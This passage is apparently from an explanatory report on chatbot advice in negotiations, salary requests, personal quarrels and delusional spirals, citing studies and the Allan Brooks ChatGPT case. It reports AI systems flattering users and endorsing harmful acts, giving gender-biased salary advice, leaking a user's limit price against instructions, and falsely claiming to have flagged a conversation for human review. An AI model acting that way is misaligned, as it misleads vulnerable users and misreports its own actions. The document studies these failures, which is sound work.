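This can't be the whole explanation, because accepted offers made with the adviser's help were about as common as the delegate's and nearly as good, with an average joint gain of 3.20 against 3.29. The games differed mainly in the offers people made without help, which gained 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. The delegate's bolder offers may have encouraged other players to be bolder too, or different people may have chosen to play unaided. Time pressure may also have made the adviser less useful, because the model took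 about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to reply.

In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers earned 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. This is weak evidence that the delegate did not profit at other people's expense, since the difference could be chance and good bargainers may have been the ones who declined the help. The experiment can't show how people feel about facing an opponent with AI help, because the other side never learned whether an offer came from a person or from the model.

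The experiment also leaves out the danger in the salary example, because the players knew exactly what each chip was worth to them and had no outside offers to misjudge.

There is even less evidence on advice before a real conversation. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) had 267 people prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off, using a purpose-built AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. The purpose-built coach reduced fear the most, but the handbook did better than both AI systems on ease of use and on how capable people felt. These measures don't show whether the preparation helped people get what they asked for.

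*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) reports far larger effects from an experiment with 120 senior executives. Buyers got deals 48.2% better than their counterparts' when only the buyers had a language model, and joint gains were 84.4% higher than without AI when both sides had one. These gains are hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect of the adviser in the chip game, and relying on them would be unwise until someone repeats the experiment.

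### An assistant that hears both sides

The chatbot in the salary example went wrong partly because it had only the candidate's account. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an assistant that both sides confide in. It joins after they have made a deal and proposes a better one, which replaces the first only if both accept.

People have more reason to be open once they have agreed on a price. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. After they agree, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

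In one experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side separately in some of the pairs that reached a deal, and wrote a revised agreement. Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. The revisions kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms that most people had not thought to include, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

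People who had this help were more satisfied with their final agreement (5.64 on a seven-point scale) than those who kept their original deal (4.90). They also thought it was fairer and believed the other side was happier with it. These are opinions, though, and the researchers did not measure what the extra terms were worth. The pairs without the assistant had no conversation after their deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, or from being offered something presented as good for both sides.

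This kind of help can only improve a deal that already exists, so it would have come too late for the candidate who turned down $85,000. A similar assistant might save a deal if it were used earlier, but people would then have more reason to mislead it about their limits.

### Salary advice for different candidates

A chatbot's salary advice can also depend on who is asking. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary to request at the start of a negotiation in Denver. The questions covered junior and senior jobs in five fields, and for each job they differed only in a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant". The researchers asked each question 30 times and compared the answers across sexes, ethnic groups and types of migrant.

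The difference was statistically significant in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Some of the figures for women were substantially lower where the models treated the sexes differently, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The researchers also combined the descriptions with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The first, a "Male Asian expatriate", got significantly higher figures than the second, a "Female Hispanic refugee", in 35 of 40 comparisons. This pairing shows how far the differences can add up, but it is little guide to what a typical user would get. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

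More recent models still differ in how they advise men and women. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*) sent 80,000 requests to four models about candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a single average across models would mean little. In the salary example, the bargaining range is $10,000, so a candidate who aims $5,000 too low could lose half of it to the employer.

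The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. When 500 American adults rated the same terms, those the models favoured for women were generally the ones people associate with caring for a family. The prompts had not mentioned children or any preference about working hours.

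This resembles the stock answers that models give on business strategy, but with one stock answer for women and another for men. It isn't sycophancy, because the candidates had expressed no wish for the models to agree with. Each piece of advice may look sensible on its own, and a woman told to ask about flexible hours can't see that a man with the same record would have been told about shares. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice, so its effect on actual pay is unknown.

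The way a request signals the user's background also changes the advice. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a direct statement, earlier conversations or, for Black users, dialect. On average, names and earlier conversations led to little difference in advice between the two groups. Dialect and direct statements led to differences more often, and the direction of the gap sometimes changed with the signal.

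An audit that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when users state their background, or find one that other signals would not produce, so it is hard to say how large the bias is in everyday use. It also means leaving one's sex out of a question may not be enough to avoid the bias. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant with a memory may already have the information from earlier chats.

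### When a model bargains for its user

Some companies use AI agents to negotiate, not just to advise. Walmart began using one in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use such agents.

An agent needs to know its user's reservation price and keep it secret. If the candidate's agent reveals that the candidate would accept $80,000, the employer has no reason to offer more. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several small OpenAI models, when playing the seller, often revealed their lowest price early although their instructions forbade it. People in the same task settled at about $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. Two of the models drifted towards $225,000, the seller's limit, whichever side they were on, so as sellers they got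 little more than their minimum.

Stronger models bargain better, which puts people with weaker ones at a disadvantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then made deals without consulting them again. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

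The company also ran the market three more times as a test. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Using items that sold more than once across all four runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so people with Haiku did worse by roughly an eighth of the price. Opus once sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

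The users hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred the results they got with Haiku. Some of them may have cared more about what they bought than about a few dollars. But people normally see only the deal their own agent made, so they can't know that another model would have got more for the bike.

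It is uncertain how much money people lose by using a weaker model to negotiate, because the participants in the experiment were volunteers from the company that makes both the weaker and the stronger model, and they traded small items with colleagues. In the simulated consumer market of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with a weaker model paid only about 2% more than buyers with a stronger one.

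Users in Anthropic's marketplace could not make up the difference by telling their agents to be tough. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and this gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for those prices.

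## Advice on personal disputes

In a quarrel, as in a negotiation, a chatbot usually gets only one side's account. The two people often have to go on living or working together, so advice that helps one of them win the argument can still leave both worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared personal advice from 11 language models with advice from people. They then ran experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how a chatbot's approval affects someone who has fallen out with another person.

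The models approved of users' actions far more often than people did. Participants who got approval felt more in the right, and were less willing to apologise, than participants who got disapproval. But every participant got one or the other, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

### How often the models took the user's side

The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements in which people mentioned doing or considering something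 potentially harmful, such as lying about when they had sent some documents or pasting a supervisor's signature onto their work.

For each set, the researchers measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

| Prompts | Endorsed by the models, on average | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|
| General personal advice | 87% | 39% |
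| Reddit posts judged at fault | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| Potentially harmful acts | 47% | No comparison |

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. Readers said the writer should have taken the rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The models differed widely in how often they endorsed harmful acts. In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025), the rate was 22% for a small Qwen model, 25% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 29% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 57% for GPT-5, 67% for GPT-4o and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models. The 47% average covers 20 kinds of harm, including rudeness and irresponsibility. It is not a rate for crimes, because illegal acts made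 up only about 5% of the statements.

### 49 percent or 49 percentage points

The paper's abstract says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely to side with the user, but Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, takes the figure to mean percentage points.

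Lee is right. The 49 is a difference in percentage points, not a percentage increase. People endorsed the user in 39% of the general advice cases. A rate 49% higher would be about 58%, but the preprint gives rates from 77% to 94% for the 11 models. Their average is 48 percentage points above the human rate, or more than twice as high. According to Stanford (2026), the university where most of the researchers work, the 49 combines this gap with the 51-point gap on the Reddit posts. No percentage increase can be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

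These rates leave out most of the replies, because most took no clear side. Based on the preprint's counts, the models clearly approved in about 25% of all their replies to general advice questions and clearly disapproved in 3%. People clearly approved in 12% and clearly disapproved in 19%. The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the bigger difference is that they rarely told anyone they were wrong.

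For harmful acts, the models clearly approved in only about 10% of all replies and clearly disapproved in 12%. Reports that models endorsed harmful behaviour 47% of the time can therefore mislead. Some of the other replies may have helped the user without commenting on the act, which a user could take as approval, but the researchers' human labellers often disagreed about which replies did so.

The Reddit result also calls for caution. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have cleared about half of these writers. Even a fair judge would sometimes disagree with Reddit, and because the researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, every disagreement counted as siding with the user.

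How much a user can learn from a model's approval also depends on how often the model sides with people who are in the right. Suppose it sides with 95% of them and with 51% of people who are in the wrong. If a user has an even chance of being in the right, the model's approval raises that chance to only about 65%, because it also approves of so many people who are in the wrong. Its disapproval lowers the chance to about 9%, so the user would learn much more from disapproval than from approval.

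### What approval did to people

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Readers had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother in front of relatives that her aunt actually raised her.

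Participants did not know what the Reddit readers had decided. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. In the pregnancy dispute, the approving reply said it was natural to share such news and that the man had tried to be considerate. The disapproving reply said he should have waited and told his parents in private.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of messages. To take part, they needed to have had a conflict like one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it, or hurting a sibling by not inviting them to a small party. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

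All participants then rated how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into one measure of willingness to make amends. The table shows the average ratings after approval minus those after disapproval.

| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
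|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

News reports often gave the live chat results as percentages. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that people became 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. These figures are differences in average ratings, not shares of people who changed their minds. When people rated how right they were on the seven-point scale, those who had chatted with the approving model averaged about 5.2 and the others about 4.2.

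The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. A half-point difference in willingness to make amends is modest, but it came from a single conversation.

The researchers also analysed letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after reading a disapproving verdict, compared with 50% after an approving one. This analysis was exploratory. At least in the first experiment, the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so they may have partly repeated the verdict they had just read.

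One possible reason for the effects is that the approving model rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving model. The man with the pregnancy news has little reason to think about his sister-in-law after reading that he handled things as well as he could. But the researchers had told the models which side to take, and they did not test a model that approved of the user while also describing how the other person might feel.

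The tone of the replies did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less when told it came from AI, but its verdict influenced them about as much. Labeling advice as written by a chatbot would therefore probably not protect users from its influence.

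### Users liked the approval and did not seem to notice the slant

Participants rated the quality of approving replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Each participant dealt with only one model and did not choose between the two, so these are differences between groups.

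Training on ratings like these can make a chatbot more sycophantic, and Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to fix this because agreement also keeps people coming back. None of the companies directly commented on the study, according to Fortune (2026). Still, other evidence suggests that users don't want more flattery, even if they like agreeable answers.

Participants rated the approving and disapproving models as equally objective, according to TUN's *Stanford Study Warns AI Advice Can Make Users More Self-Centered*. In the preprint, when participants wrote about their impressions, 7% spontaneously called the approving model objective or unbiased and 8% said the same of the disapproving one. The difference was not significant. The published paper says participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, but 7% is not very frequent.

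This is indirect evidence that people could not tell the models apart. The researchers do not report asking participants to guess whether the model was set up to agree, and participants could not compare its answer with the other model's. A fair adviser would sometimes approve too, so one approving answer is no reason for suspicion. The other person in the quarrel might have got the same approval, since models often endorse both sides when each asks separately.

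In the second experiment, approval had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel because it seems neutral may therefore be especially easy to sway. In a news release quoted by TUN, Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know chatbots can flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic.

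### What the experiments did not compare

The main problem with the experiments is that they didn't compare the approving model with an impartial adviser or with no chatbot at all. The preprint shows that the other model in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite and empathetic. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) nonetheless calls this model "more impartial".

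The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. If people who had not used a chatbot would have rated themselves 5.2 for being in the right, the approving model changed nothing, and the whole gap came from the disapproving model lowering ratings to 4.2. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the whole gap came from the approving model raising ratings to 5.2. Their rating would probably have been somewhere in between.

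Cheng and colleagues write that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. That would make a neutral chatbot hard to build, but they could still have included a group that thought or wrote about the conflict without getting advice.

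PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants talked about politics with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one that had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. A similar experiment on personal conflicts could separate the effects of approval and disapproval.

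The live chats also had no standard for who was in the right. The researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Neither model's verdict depended on the facts, so neither was informative. The disapproving model, for example, told users they were wrong whether they had left a sibling out of a party for a good reason or out of spite. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better in this respect, because Reddit readers had at least judged each case.

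The approving model was fairly realistic, though. When the researchers gave the chat histories to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users' actions about as often as the approving model had, and much more often than the disapproving one. So the experiments show that the kind of verdict people were likely to get in 2025 left them surer of themselves than the opposite verdict would have, but they don't show that a person who had quarrelled with a friend would have been more likely to apologise without asking ChatGPT. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, before anyone could sleep on it or talk to a friend.

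### An experiment that included an ordinary chatbot

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the results of a smaller experiment, which Braden Hall and William Hart published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

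People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that they were thinking harder about the problem.

The default and validating chatbots had similar effects on how much people liked them and how hard people seemed to think. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary models behave like their approving model, and extends it to how users respond. However, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the two, because each chatbot had only about 146 users, assuming equal groups.

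The signs of harder thinking could also have other explanations. People may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more only to defend themselves against a chatbot that disagrees with them. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues could at least compare people's conclusions with the Reddit verdict. Lee mentions no such standard for Hall and Hart's experiment, and no comparison group without a chatbot. The experiment therefore suggests that a challenging chatbot gets people to do more of the reasoning themselves, but not that they make better decisions about their relationships.

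Hall and Hart ask whether AI makes people think less carefully or whether people's wish for validation leads AI to validate them, and lean towards the second. Their results fit this explanation, since people preferred the chatbot that validated them. But they did not examine how companies train their models, so the experiment can't show that this preference is why the default chatbot behaves as it does.

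If a chatbot challenges every user, its challenges don't show who was right in a dispute, but its questions can still be useful. Lee gives the example of someone who wants to hear that they shouldn't be the first to get in touch after a quarrel. The chatbot might point out that the other person could be thinking the same thing, and ask what the user would lose by not getting in touch. The user can answer that from what they know about the relationship, even though the chatbot has heard only one side.

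## Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The experiments on personal disputes measured the effect of one short conversation, but Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next.

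The New York Times reported the story in detail. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who criticised the GPT-4o update, then obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published his analysis in October 2025. The case is therefore much better documented than Krafton's, where the chief executive deleted the most important chats.

### From thought experiments to a world in danger

Brooks started by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT, according to a summary of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. The conversation took about 300 hours, or more than 14 hours a day on average. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that his formula had limitless potential, and later that the technology the world relies on was in imminent danger.

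Each step towards such a belief can look small. A person tries out an idea, and the chatbot calls it important. The idea now seems worth the effort, so the person develops it further, and the chatbot praises the new version too. Before long, the conversation assumes that the person has discovered something. If the discovery is powerful, it might also be dangerous, and the person would then have a duty to warn people.

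To measure how often ChatGPT went along with Brooks, Adler ran a sample of 200 messages through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had helped develop. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI already had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

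OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update at the end of April, before Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT. Restoring the previous version evidently did not prevent a case like this.

### How each reply builds on the last

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If a user claims to have found a revolutionary formula and the next hundred messages treat it as real, the conversation resembles a story about a genius, and another admiring reply fits it better than a sudden objection.

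The user's messages change too. After a lot of praise, the user writes with more confidence and takes more for granted, which gives the model less reason to challenge the basic idea. A sycophantic model can therefore lead someone to believe something absurd by agreeing with one small step at a time.

The Decoder describes a mathematical model, from a team led by MIT researchers, in which flattery makes even an ideally rational user certain of something false. The model reduces a complicated belief to a single yes-or-no question, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens to real people. But it suggests that people don't have to be foolish or ill to be convinced of something false.

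### Fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times. One of his questions began "You're not just hyping me up, right".

Suppose someone in Brooks's position initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the discovery is real. They assume ChatGPT is twice as likely to say yes if the discovery is real as if it isn't, and they treat each answer as new evidence. Each yes then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99. After seven yeses the odds are 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%. After 14 the probability is over 99%. But if ChatGPT would have said yes either way, its answers aren't evidence, and the probability should still be 1% after 50 of them.

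Asking the chatbot again in the same conversation is a poor check because it answers from the same text that led to the problem. That text contains dozens of the chatbot's earlier endorsements, which a "no" would contradict, and shows which answer the user hopes for. The chatbot also gets no new facts between questions, so it has little basis for reassessing the formula.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested this with simulated users who made delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. The models pushed back openly when Luthra told them to be honest, told them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asked them partway through to assess their own behaviour. But once the simulated user returned to the original subject, the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

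When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticised them correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the agreement. Luthra's best explanation is that a brief correction can't outweigh the model's many earlier endorsements, but the experiments did not test this directly. The samples were small, and most of the attempted corrections involved only Haiku 5.5.

### A second chatbot, and a report that ChatGPT never sent

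Google's Gemini helped Brooks out of his delusion. Gemini was another company's model, and it had not spent three weeks developing the idea with him. The lack of shared history probably mattered more. The models Luthra tested affirmed claims within a conversation that they criticised outside it, and a later version of Gemini did badly in a long simulated conversation with a delusional user.

A correction can also work on beliefs that a chatbot was instructed to encourage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model told to argue either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised people's belief substantially, and these participants trusted AI more than those who heard the case against. Later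 corrections reversed the increase in belief. However, these people had started out unsure and had not spent 300 hours on the theory, so a belief like Brooks's may be harder to correct.

After Brooks realised ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It repeatedly said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

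These claims came too late to have helped cause the delusion, but they fit the same pattern. Brooks now believed that something had gone badly wrong, and ChatGPT generated a story in which he was right and help was coming. A chatbot generates descriptions of its own actions the same way it generates its other replies, so a user needs other evidence that an action took place, such as a confirmation from the company.

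Brooks also contacted OpenAI himself several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, the support team's replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, and included advice about personalisation settings. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

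### What long conversations do to agreement

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can become less reliable in long chats. A test with a single question can't detect this, so researchers have started to simulate longer conversations.

The simplest approach is to keep repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that did this with seven models. They affirmed the false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Even 12.3% is far below the rate of agreement in Brooks's transcript, perhaps because the number of sides of a square is easier to check than a new formula that the chatbot has helped to invent.

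In a test closer to the Brooks case, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had several models hold long conversations with an invented user who showed symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini were the least safe, and Claude and the newest GPT model in the test were the safest, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. As the conversations went on, the safer models became more cautious, while the less safe ones became less reliable.

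A long conversation does not always make a model more agreeable, because it also contains more evidence that the user is unwell. A model trained to detect this evidence can use it, but one that mainly follows the tone of the conversation will increasingly go along with the user.

In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues looked at how the user's side of a conversation changes. They had a small model imitate real Reddit users, using five posts from each, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. Some of these users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations or feeling detached from reality. The others had posted only about subjects such as cooking or physics.

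The researchers also trained a program to score each message from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled posts from the first group of forums. Scores rose over the conversation for simulated users from those forums and stayed level or fell for the rest. The increase was much smaller when the researchers had the chatbot take the user's current score into account.

Together with Luthra's results, this suggests that a model may need continual information about where a conversation is heading, because a single instruction to be honest wears off. But a language model played the user in both studies, and it may go along with whatever the chatbot writes. The Illinois researchers say their results are not clinical claims. Their score also counts talk of feeling unreal as delusion-related, although a person can describe that feeling without believing anything false.

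### What stored memory adds

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages, but many assistants can store information about a user and bring it into later chats. A false belief formed in one conversation can then carry over into the next one. If the stored notes describe the user as the discoverer of a new formula, the assistant starts the next chat with that as a fact.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* warns that mirroring, flattery and persistent memory can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. This clinical warning is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that stored notes can also make the chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. But their profiles were invented and only a paragraph long, so months of real memories could have a larger or smaller effect.

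Users can also carry a belief from one chat to the next themselves. In chat logs that researchers have studied, one person asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". None of the new conversations gave an independent view, because each began with the conclusion of the last.

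### Chat logs from 19 people

That person was one of 19 people studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The participants, or in some cases their relatives, reported that chatbot use had caused psychological harm. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a Gemini model label every message. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time in a sample of 560.

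Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories much like Brooks's formula, such as theories about faster-than-light travel. Nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

The chatbots often restated what the user said, extended it, and then said it had grand implications. They attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. When one user wondered whether being unable to feel stillness might prevent an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

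Moore and colleagues report that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, averaged across participants, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy that includes merely summarising what the user had said, which a good listener also does. Adler's figure of 85% for Brooks measured agreement more directly, but came from a small sample of messages from one conversation.

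Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking. But people who are already deeply involved probably also talk for longer and draw out more of these messages, and the logs aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

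The study has no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots heavily without coming to harm. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The percentages therefore describe conversations that had already gone wrong and can't be used to estimate how likely that is to happen.

CBS News describes a man with a similar experience who had used ChatGPT to talk through painful memories. It told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent six months and a lot of money on a free therapy chatbot, and withdrew from his family, before he learned about Brooks from a television report.

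### How newer models respond

In 2025 most models responded poorly to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight of them in 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grew over 12 turns. All eight tended to go along with the delusion, and they offered help or a safety warning in only about a third of the turns that called for one. According to Columbia Magazine, Columbia University researchers sent delusional messages to several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and got an appropriate reply about half the time. The free versions failed most often.

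The simulation by the New York and London researchers, published in April 2026, found large differences between models. Futurism reports that when the invented user worried that a malevolent being might be in the mirror, GPT-4o accepted the idea and suggested calling a paranormal investigator. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 tended to affirm the user's beliefs and add to them. Claude and the newer GPT model did better, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem.

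Other evidence suggests progress, at least at OpenAI. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories. Telling other models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting false theories. But refusing an instruction to mislead somebody is easier than noticing, over several weeks, that a friendly conversation has become delusional. Moore and colleagues still found sycophantic and delusional messages from GPT-5 in their logs, though too few to compare it with GPT-4o. Haiku 5.5, which Luthra tested in November 2026, still went back to affirming delusional claims after criticising them.

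Most of these tests also differ from ordinary use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers usually send messages to a model through a developer interface and rarely test the apps people use. An app can add the company's instructions and stored memories, so its replies may be safer or less safe than those in the tests.

### How rare such cases appear to be

News reports often call these experiences "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains that this is not a clinical diagnosis. The term covers people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and people whose existing delusions get worse. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis usually involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations and disorganised speech.

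The known cases are few compared with the number of users. In October 2025 Fortune cited an estimate that at least 17 people had reportedly fallen into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include allegations of delusions and suicide.

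None of these numbers shows how common such experiences are. News reports favour dramatic cases, and case notes miss people who, like Brooks, had no psychiatric history and may never have seen a psychiatrist. Even if only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were affected, that would be 12,000 people.

OpenAI has the conversations, so it could estimate the rate better than outsiders could. But Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, as Santa Clara University notes in discussing OpenAI's figures on distressed users.

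Some people are probably at much higher risk than others. At one large medical centre, 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode, according to Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. This doesn't show that chatbots caused the episodes. They might have begun anyway, and someone in the early stages of psychosis may turn to a chatbot because it is always available and rarely objects. The Columbia researchers see no reason to think that chatbot use alone causes psychosis.

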